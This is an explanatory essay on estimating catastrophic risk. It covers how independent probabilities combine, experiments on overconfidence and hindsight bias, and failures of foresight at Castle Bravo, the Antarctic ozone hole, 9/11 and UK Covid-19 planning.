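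In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people choices between bets. In one, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time, from a bag in which 90 per cent were red. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Most also preferred the simple 50 per cent bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red, which had a 52 per cent chance of winning. The chances are so close that these choices show the direction of the error but very little about its size.

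Independence is a strong assumption. It means that the chance of each danger is the same whether or not the others occur. The table shows how much the totals change if this assumption is false.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one of seven 10% dangers | Chance that all seven 90% safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers, or failures, never coincide | 70% | 30% |
| They are independent | 52% | 48% |
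| They always coincide | 10% | 90% |

Real dangers probably fall between the last two rows, since a war could cause a famine or help a disease spread. Multiplying as if the dangers were independent would then overstate the chance of at least one disaster. It would also understate the chance of several at once, which may be the more serious problem for civilisation.

The same arithmetic can be used to check reassurances. Yudkowsky warns against arguments that a technology poses no existential danger "because A, B, C, D, and E" when the failure of any one of these could be fatal. Each reason added to such an argument lowers the chance that all of them hold, even though it can make the argument feel stronger. If the five reasons are independent and each is 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is only 59 per cent. If there are instead five independent defences, any one of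 which would be enough, and each is 90 per cent likely to work, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 100,000.

The number of items on the list can also distort the estimate. Suppose people are reluctant to give any named danger a probability below 1 per cent. Ten independent dangers would then produce a total of about 10 per cent, and a hundred would produce about 63 per cent, even if most of them were absurd. Similarly, if people never give more than 99 per cent to any step in a plan, dividing the plan into a hundred steps reduces its estimated chance of success to about 37 per cent at most. A useful check is to estimate the total directly as well as by combining the parts. A large gap between the two answers means that the result depends heavily on how the analyst divided the problem.

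### Writing down what one does not know

Another approach is to ask people what information they are missing. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tested whether this reduces overconfidence, which they measured as people's average confidence in their answers minus the percentage they got right. Someone who is 70 per cent confident on average but gets 60 per cent right is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

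Walters and colleagues first asked 134 students to answer trivia questions and list their reasons for feeling more or less confident. Students whose reasons dealt more with missing information were less overconfident. But people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention gaps in their knowledge, so the researchers ran two experiments to find out which caused which.

In one experiment, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. Before stating their confidence, some had to write down two unknown facts that would have helped them choose. For example, someone asked which of four cars had the largest engine might write that she didn't know what one of the models was. Others had to write down two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right, an older technique called considering the alternative. Overconfidence was 23.5 percentage points among people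 who did neither, 17.2 among those who considered the alternative, and 15.5 among those who listed unknowns.

Part of that improvement may be luck. People who listed unknowns were 4.3 points less confident than people who did neither, and they were also 3.7 points more accurate. Walters and colleagues had not expected the exercise to improve accuracy, and this gain was small enough to be due to chance.

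The other experiment gives cleaner evidence. In it, 250 people each answered ten two-option questions normally and then ten more using one of the techniques. The researchers drew the questions at random from a large database. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Considering the alternative reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, but the difference between the two techniques was not statistically significant.

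Listing unknowns also seemed to help most on topics where people had been overconfident, reducing the gap from 15.3 points to 6.8. The gap barely changed on topics where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. The evidence that the effect differed between these kinds of topic was borderline.

The implications for estimates of catastrophe are less clear. Walters and colleagues expected people who notice more gaps in their knowledge to move towards equal odds for every option. That is sensible in a quiz with two or four answers, but someone who puts the chance of global collapse this century at 1 per cent shouldn't move towards 50 per cent just because the question has two possible answers. Listing unknowns gives her a reason to trust the 1 per cent less, but doesn't show how far to change it.

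The technique also depends on what people already know. Walters and colleagues distinguish gaps that a person would recognise if prompted from gaps she could recognise only after learning something new. Asking an expert to list what she doesn't know may remind her to ask whether Iraq has enriched uranium, but it will not help someone who has never heard that nuclear weapons can require it. Similarly, a planner in 1960 who listed the unknowns about nuclear war might have written down the number of warheads or the wind direction, but she would have added the smoke only if she already suspected that it could matter.

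## Failures of imagination in four historical cases

Journalists and official inquiries tend to call a disaster a "failure of imagination", even though investigators often discover that somebody had suspected what was coming. Strictly, the phrase means failing to think of something people could have thought of, but in practice it covers four different failures.

Suppose a hillside slides into a bay and the wave floods a harbour town. The town may have been unprepared for any of four reasons. Perhaps nobody had thought that a landslide could cause such a wave (an idea nobody had). Perhaps a geologist had described the danger in a journal that no one at the town hall reads (an unheard warning). The council may have read her paper and judged a landslide too unlikely to bother with (a dismissed warning), or it may have agreed with her and voted for a warning siren but never bought one (a neglected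 warning).

Trying harder to imagine dangers helps only when nobody has thought of the danger. If a warning went unheard, the remedy is better communication, and if it was heard but neglected, the remedy is money or the authority to act. A council that dismissed a landslide warning had still imagined the landslide, and it may even have judged the odds correctly, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

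To sort a real case, we need evidence from before the event. Later testimony is weaker because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, opens by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who observed that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure and ambiguous before it.

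### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), two to three times what its designers expected. Accounts of the predicted yield differ slightly. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives a maximum of 6.

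The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest was the slightly heavier lithium-7. The designers (Nuclear Secrecy Blog) assumed that only one of the two isotopes would react. They were counting on this reaction:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium.

Tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, then fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. But a fast enough neutron can also break up lithium-7:

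lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron.

The second reaction also produces tritium, which The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* calls a "tritium bonus", and it releases a neutron that can cause further reactions. The designers had treated more than half of the lithium as almost inert, but it acted as fuel.

Castle Bravo's designers predicted its yield before the test and had every reason to get it right, so their prediction is the best evidence of what they had not thought of. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the tests and later directed Los Alamos, recalled decades later that they had missed the lithium-7 reaction entirely. Physicists of the early 1950s could probably have measured the reaction, so this looks like a failure of imagination in the strict sense. Secrecy also meant that very few people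 could have noticed the gap.

The wind was a second cause of the fallout, which spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The test's commanders knew that the explosion would throw up radioactive debris, so they checked the wind forecasts. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency's 1982 history of the tests, the forecasts became less favourable during the night before the explosion, with some winds blowing towards inhabited islands, but the commanders went ahead. Although the yield surprised everyone involved, the commanders had dismissed a warning about the wind, and even a 6-megaton bomb would have sent some fallout the same way.

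### The Antarctic ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go through a cycle:

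Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Governments partly acted on this warning. The United States banned most sprays containing the gases in 1978. Scientists then revised their models, and their forecasts became less alarming. In 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued releases to reduce the world's ozone by only 2 to 4 per cent in the long run.

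In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay were about a third lower than in the 1960s. The loss was already about ten times as large as the one forecast for the whole world.

The models lacked a set of reactions that take place on cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Modellers had generally assumed that gases up there react only with other gases, and under that assumption the chlorine escapes slowly. But in the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere falls below about −78 °C and thin clouds form. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react quickly on the surface of the particles:

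HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.

The chlorine gas builds up in the dark. When the sun returns in spring, light splits it into atoms that attack ozone. Because the nitric acid stays in the particles, the air loses the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found high concentrations of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low.

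No forecast published before 1985 described a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so nobody had thought of its mechanism, or at least nobody had worked it out. Scientists already knew most of what they needed to do so. Satellite researchers had described the polar clouds by 1982, and chemists knew that surfaces can speed up reactions.

Shigeru Chubachi, who worked at Japan's Syowa station, presented unusually low Antarctic ozone readings at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little attention. NASA's satellite had also recorded low values, but its software marked readings below 180 units as probable errors because nobody expected real ones to be so low. NASA's researchers kept these readings, contrary to the popular story that the computer threw them away, and were already examining them when the British paper appeared. Still, marking unexpected readings as errors makes it harder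 to discover that the expectations are wrong.

Even so, the 1974 warning was very useful, because foreseeing a danger even roughly can help people respond much faster. Chemists already understood how chlorine destroys ozone, so they could explain the hole within about two years, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases.

### 11 September 2001

In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission said the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. Yet it also wrote that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined", and collected a good deal of evidence for this, all predating the attacks.

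| When | Warning or exercise | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A captured plotter tells Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters | No government-wide analysis of the method |
| August 1998 | Intelligence agencies hear that a group of Libyans hopes to crash a plane into the World Trade Center | They cannot corroborate it |
| September 1998 | Agencies circulate a report of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city | They cannot corroborate it |
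| 1998 | White House adviser Richard Clarke runs a paper exercise in which terrorists fly a stolen Learjet towards Washington | Officials find no clear solution |
| August 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) list a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios | They judge it unlikely |
| Before the attacks | Military planners consider an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashes into the Pentagon | They drop it, partly as too unrealistic |

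The FAA's analysts had considered a suicide hijacking, but they gave it too little weight because they misunderstood what the hijackers would want. They thought that al Qaeda would hijack a plane to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide hijacking "does not offer an opportunity for dialogue". Their conclusion followed sensibly from this mistaken premise. The Commission notes that al Qaeda and other groups had already used suicide truck bombs.

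The military planners made a different assumption. They expected hijacked aircraft to come from overseas, which would leave time to identify and intercept them.

In his 1962 foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Past experience probably encouraged this confusion in 2001, since al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before that September. Clarke was among the most worried officials, but a week before the attacks, when he urged a colleague to imagine the day after one, he wrote of "hundreds" of dead. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Clarke also told the Commission that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports.

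The CIA's Counterterrorist Center comes closest to a failure of imagination in the strict sense. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts think through how an enemy might attack, identify the signs that would reveal the plan, look for those signs, and prepare defences. The Commission found that the Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believes that if it had, analysts would soon have realised that the plotters needed someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001, an FBI report described potential terrorists' interest in aircraft training in Arizona. In August, agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Senior CIA officials received a briefing on the arrest entitled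 "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it did not affect the warnings they issued.

So the attacks were mainly a case of a dismissed warning, with elements of the other failures in particular agencies. Rumsfeld's description of them as an unknown unknown doesn't fit the government as a whole. Treating the table as a description of the coming attack would also be unfair, because the reports named different groups, aircraft and targets, and an official could reasonably have doubted each of them. Clarke admits that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once. The better criticism is that the government lacked defences that would have helped against many versions of the plot, such as stronger cockpit doors. The Commission thinks a serious study of the scenario could have suggested such defences.

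### Planning for Covid-19

Heather Hallett, who chairs the United Kingdom's official Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in the *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The UK government's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease. An influenza pandemic killed up to 820,000 people in the first, and a new disease other than influenza killed 200 people and made 2,000 ill in the second. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the figure for influenza and over 1,100 times the figure for a new disease.

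The number was small because the health department based its scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,000 people worldwide and killed no one in Britain. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described an event on that scale as likely but added that no one could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Officials used the number but in effect lost this caveat. They made much the same mistake as the residents of flood plains who prepared only for floods as large as the last one.

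The choice of scenario mattered because each led to different precautions. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. For rare dangerous infections, hospitals and health officials isolated patients and traced their contacts, but only on a tiny scale. England's four special centres for such airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Nobody had planned to trace contacts or impose quarantine for a disease as widespread as influenza.

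Hallett found that a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable, and rejected the claim some witnesses made to the inquiry that Covid-19 was a black swan. Some of her evidence came from experts who testified in 2023 with the benefit of hindsight, but there is also good evidence from before the pandemic. The World Health Organization put the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities in 2017. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that could cause the next pandemic. The British planners had also considered other respiratory viruses, and believed that a country ready for influenza would be "ready for anything".

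The planning was therefore mainly a dismissed warning, but officials also neglected warnings they had accepted. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before and set out 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison. For councils, the exercise was an unheard warning, because the Local Government Association, which represents them, did not learn of it until 2022.

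Eight months later, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The report on the exercise judged the country's preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers set up a board to fix the problems, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Ministers had partly imagined even the national lockdown, which Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". In February 2017, they agreed to consider whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home during a pandemic, but the board then left this out of its work plan.

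The inquiry's later reports support the view that planning for the wrong disease was only part of the problem. In November 2025, Hallett summed up the response of the UK's governments as "too little, too late" (quoted in NEN's *COVID verdict*). The lessons in the November report include planning for multiple scenarios, although the inquiry accepts that no plan will ever be complete (reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). In March 2026, the inquiry found that early infection control in hospitals was based on the false assumption that the virus spread by physical contact instead of through the air (The Irish Times, *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds*, 2026).

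The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Procurement (Module 5) Report* (2026) followed in July and dealt with medical supplies. UKNIP's *Covid Inquiry finds billions wasted on PPE as NHS entered pandemic unprepared* reports that only about a third of the face masks in England's emergency stockpile were usable when the pandemic began. The rest would have been just as useless against influenza, the danger officials had thought about for years.

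The planners have a reasonable defence. Influenza was and remains the most predictable pandemic threat. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett herself agrees that nobody could have expected the country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But adding one scenario for a severe pandemic other than influenza would have taken little work and might have prompted someone to ask how the country would trace a hundred thousand contacts.

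### Who had thought of it

The table sorts the cases by the detail that would have changed the precautions.

| Case | What the planning lacked | Who had thought of it beforehand | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | The lithium-7 reaction | Apparently nobody on the project | An idea nobody had |
| Ozone hole | Fast reactions on cloud particles | Apparently nobody who had worked out the result | An idea nobody had |
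| 11 September | Defences against suicide hijackers | Several agencies, including the FAA | A dismissed warning |
| Covid-19 | A severe pandemic other than influenza | Many scientists, and to some extent the planners | A dismissed warning |

As far as the record shows, nobody foresaw two of the four cases. It is harder to find a case that only the responsible body failed to foresee. Covid-19 comes closest, because the official risk assessment had no scenario for it while outside scientists were warning of one. But the planners had thought of new respiratory viruses and wrongly assumed that their influenza plans would be adequate. The number of such cases is therefore one if we go by the written assessment and none if we go by what officials had considered. Whether 11 September was foreseen also depends on which agency we mean, because the FAA had considered a suicide hijacking but the Counterterrorist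 Center had never analysed one.

In the two cases that nobody foresaw, people lacked a fact of chemistry or physics. In the other two, people had thought of the danger but misjudged how likely or how serious it was. Four cases are far too few to show that governments are generally the only ones surprised by enemies and diseases, while everyone is surprised by nature.

All four dangers also belonged to categories that someone had already listed. The bomb designers knew that a yield could differ from the prediction, atmospheric chemists expected ozone loss, the FAA worried about hijackings, and British officials ranked a pandemic among the country's greatest risks. A catch-all entry would have helped little in any of these cases, because the error was in the estimate for a danger already listed, as with the planner who had included nuclear war but not its smoke.

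### The warnings nobody remembers

These cases are famous because they ended badly, which makes them a poor sample. Warnings of disasters that never happened are mostly forgotten, and so are the officials who were right to ignore them. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, at a time when warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands and probably hundreds of thousands.

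Suppose experts warn of 200 different disasters over fifty years. Ten of them happen, and so do five that nobody warned about. A historian who studies the 15 disasters will find that experts had warned of ten, or 67 per cent, and may conclude that governments should listen more. But an official who receives the 200 warnings will find that only ten, or 5 per cent, come true.

Whether the official should have acted depends on the costs. If each disaster does £10 billion of damage, a warning with a 5 per cent chance of coming true means an expected loss of £500 million. A precaution that reliably prevents the damage is worth buying for £100 million but not for £1 billion. Ignoring a warning that turns out to be true can therefore be the right decision, but a case study that starts from the disaster will make it look foolish.

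Inquiries also search records much harder than anyone does when there has been no disaster. Hallett's team identified more than 18,000 relevant documents for its first report. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a remark that looked prophetic by luck, the chance of finding at least one such remark would be about 97 per cent. Luck doesn't explain Exercise Alice, which officials designed to test the country's readiness for a coronavirus. But a stray memo is weak evidence of foresight until somebody has searched for similar memos about disasters that never happened.

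False alarms can also do harm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and researchers linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security. She also warns that unwarranted alarms make people cynical about serious outbreaks.

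The sample leaves out successes as well. Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 2001. The doors prevent the attacks, so he gets no credit, and the airlines complain about the expense. Disasters that people foresaw and prevented seldom become case studies, so a collection of famous disasters makes foresight look rarer than it is. Such a collection also omits forgotten false alarms, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. The two distortions don't cancel out, because one concerns how often people foresee real dangers and the other how often their warnings come true.

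A fair test of warnings would have to start with a list of them. Researchers could take every entry in a dated document, such as a national risk assessment from 2005, and follow each for the same number of years. They would need to decide in advance what counts as the event happening, and search equally hard for evidence on every entry. They would also have to record what precautions people took, because if an event didn't happen, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

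Measuring how often disasters come as a surprise requires a different sample. Researchers could take every disaster above a fixed size, such as those that killed more than 10,000 people in a given period, and check whether earlier assessments had described each one in enough detail to change the precautions. This would give the share of large disasters that earlier assessments had missed. It would still leave out unforeseen disasters that have not yet happened, including any that would leave nobody alive to study them.

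## Hindsight bias and what past surprises teach

A historian who wants to count how often disasters came as a surprise has to establish what people expected beforehand. She already knows what happened, and hindsight bias makes that knowledge hard to set aside. If past disasters look more foreseeable to her than they were, she will count too few surprises and probably underestimate the risk of new ones.

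### The British and the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias for his doctoral dissertation. He writes in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor partly inspired them. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

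The students then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read an added final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened. The British actually won, so three of these four groups read something false, but they had no way of knowing that. The table shows the average answers from groups of 20 students.

| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told that this outcome happened |
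|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events, and the probability rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Few students called the outcome certain. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' late caution at 5.8, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

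These students had not necessarily made a mistake, because the outcome of a war is evidence about how strong the two sides were. So Fischhoff told another group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their answers were still 9.2 points higher on average. A third group guessed the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, after three to six months 84 per cent of them overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed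 had happened.

Many events that these forecasters had called extremely unlikely or impossible did happen. But when they recalled their estimates a few months later, they remembered almost no such cases, so they no longer knew that they had been wrong about what could happen.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are similar. With a difference of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't.

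Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page from a group that promotes open research, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to find the effect. A simple tally of these results could mislead, because a study with few participants can miss a moderate effect. Together with the meta-analyses, they still favour a real effect, but a smaller and less universal one than its reputation suggests.

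### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three components of the feeling that "I knew it all along". Suppose a dam bursts. An engineer who had put the chance at 5 per cent may remember having said 15 (memory distortion), believe that the dam was bound to burst given its condition (inevitability), or believe that she could have predicted the collapse (foreseeability).

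Someone can believe that a disaster was inevitable without believing that it was foreseeable. They may think, for example, that a dam was bound to burst but that nobody could have known, because the crack was inside the wall. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who were in control tend to say they could never have seen a failure coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. After a disaster, then, the officials responsible may underestimate how foreseeable it was, and the journalists criticising them may overestimate it.

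According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that makes sense of what happened. Official inquiries and history books aim to provide such explanations. Someone who learns about the Antarctic ozone hole through a tidy sequence of chemical reactions may find it hard to see why no one predicted it.

### The drawbridge at Duluth

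The bias matters most when people have to judge whether someone took enough care. American courts often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. The court is supposed to use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

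Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator therefore made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

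One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors, who heard nearly the same testimony but also learned that the city had hired nobody and that a flood had damaged a bakery. Of the 25 planners, 76 per cent thought the operator unnecessary, while 57 per cent of the 51 jurors found the city negligent for not hiring one.

The planners probably had the stronger argument. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood like this one also required something to block the water. But the bridge was new, so the old records were not conclusive.

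For half of the jurors, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning seemed to make no difference: 56 per cent of these jurors found the city negligent, compared with 58 per cent of the others. This shows that the warning did not reliably correct hindsight bias. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points, so it does not show that the warning was useless.

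Kamin and Rachlinski point out that their jurors only had to think about alternatives, while more successful studies made people write them down. Roese and Vohs describe one in which doctors who had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though still some. They recommend asking for only two or three alternatives, since people who struggle to list more may take the difficulty as evidence against the alternatives.

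A second experiment on negligence found a similar gap. Hastie and colleagues (1999), as described in The Jury Expert, asked people about a railway that wanted to keep running despite an order to stop. Of those who did not know the outcome, 33 per cent would have stopped the railway, while 67 per cent of those who learned that a train had crashed and spilled toxic chemicals judged the company negligent.

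Both experiments compare a decision about the future with a verdict about blame, and people may treat those as different tasks. Kamin and Rachlinski also say the planners may have been the ones who erred, by assuming that what had not yet happened would not happen. They call this a "foresight bias", and it resembles the error of residents who prepare only for floods they remember. The gap between the groups can't show which was closer to the true chance of a flood.

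### How hindsight distorts the next estimate

Someone who forgets past surprises will expect fewer in the future. Fischhoff argued in 1975 that people test their ideas about the world whenever they try to understand the past, and that hindsight makes the test too easy. If nothing in the past seems surprising, they have little reason to change their minds. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), he warns that people who see no surprises in the past may encounter many in the future.

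A small undercount can matter a good deal. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe from the dangers on her list at 6 per cent over the next century. She then looks at past catastrophes to see what share came from dangers that people at the time had not listed. If the share was *s* and she expects it to stay the same, the chance she should add for unlisted dangers is roughly

6% × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

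Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the risk from foreseen catastrophes at 6 per cent and assumes that surprises make up the same share of future risk as they did of past catastrophes. If 40 per cent of past catastrophes were surprises, she should add 4 percentage points for unforeseen ones. If hindsight makes half of those surprises look foreseeable, she will use 20 per cent and add only 1.5 points. Halving the count of surprises can therefore more than halve the allowance for new ones.

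There is little direct evidence that hindsight bias makes people overconfident about the future. Roese and Vohs cite a study of bets on horse races in which researchers induced hindsight bias in people, who then became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. But Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, writes that he knows of no empirical evidence that the bias raises confidence in later judgements.

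Hindsight can also lead people to guard against the specific form the last disaster took. Roese and Vohs use the term "myopia" for one version of this, in which people settle on the first plausible cause and stop looking for others. They draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people can see that the future might unfold in many ways but tend to link a past event to one cause or a few. People then take precautions against only those causes.

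Airports have taken narrow precautions against attacks, each addressing the previous method. In December 2001, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, and airports began to screen shoes. In August 2006, British police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives, and airports restricted liquids. In December 2009, another passenger hid explosives in his underwear.

This does not prove that security officials showed hindsight bias. Copycats exist, and voters would not forgive a government that failed to stop a repeat of the same attack. Blocking one method also forces attackers to find another, which may be harder. But it would be a mistake to treat shoe screening as protection against bombs on aircraft in general.

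Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people expect the last result to recur. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff described scientific studies to people and either told them the first result or asked them to suppose that it had occurred. Those told the result thought it more likely to appear again than those who only supposed it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants and an average difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Laboratory studies are very different from disasters, but a planner who has just lived through an influenza pandemic may similarly give too much weight to another one like it.

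### When revising upward is reasonable

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks psychologists have been too quick to call hindsight bias irrational. His paper *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) gives two reasons why learning that something happened should often make a person think the earlier evidence pointed towards it.

First, outsiders rarely know everything that the people involved knew. A railway worker may have noticed that a stretch of track felt wrong, and no court briefing will convey all of her experience. People usually have more evidence of a danger when it is real, so a derailment makes it more likely that the company had warning signs.

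Second, someone who has all the evidence may still be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two formulas to use. One formula gives an exposed person a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 per cent. If she then learns that an exposed person did get it, she should think the first formula is more likely to be right.

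A disaster can also be evidence about the size of a hazard. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a dam failure is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Her estimate for the coming year is the average, 5.5 per cent. The dam then fails within the year. A failure is ten times as likely if the hazard is 10 per cent, so the odds in favour of the higher figure go from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1. Her new estimate of the yearly hazard is

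(10/11 × 10%) + (1/11 × 1%) ≈ 9.2%.

She is right that the hazard was probably higher than she had thought, but she would be wrong to say that she had estimated it at 9.2 per cent, or that an inspector with the same information should have.

How far she should move depends on how unsure she was. If her estimate has an average *m* and a standard deviation *d*, both in percentage points, one disaster in one year should raise it by

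*d*² ÷ *m*.

Here *d* is 4.5 and *m* is 5.5, which gives a rise of 3.7 points. If she had been undecided between 5 and 6 per cent instead, the rise would have been less than 0.05 points. A year without a disaster would have lowered her estimate from 5.5 to about 5.3 per cent, so someone who revises after disasters but ignores quiet years will end up overestimating the risk.

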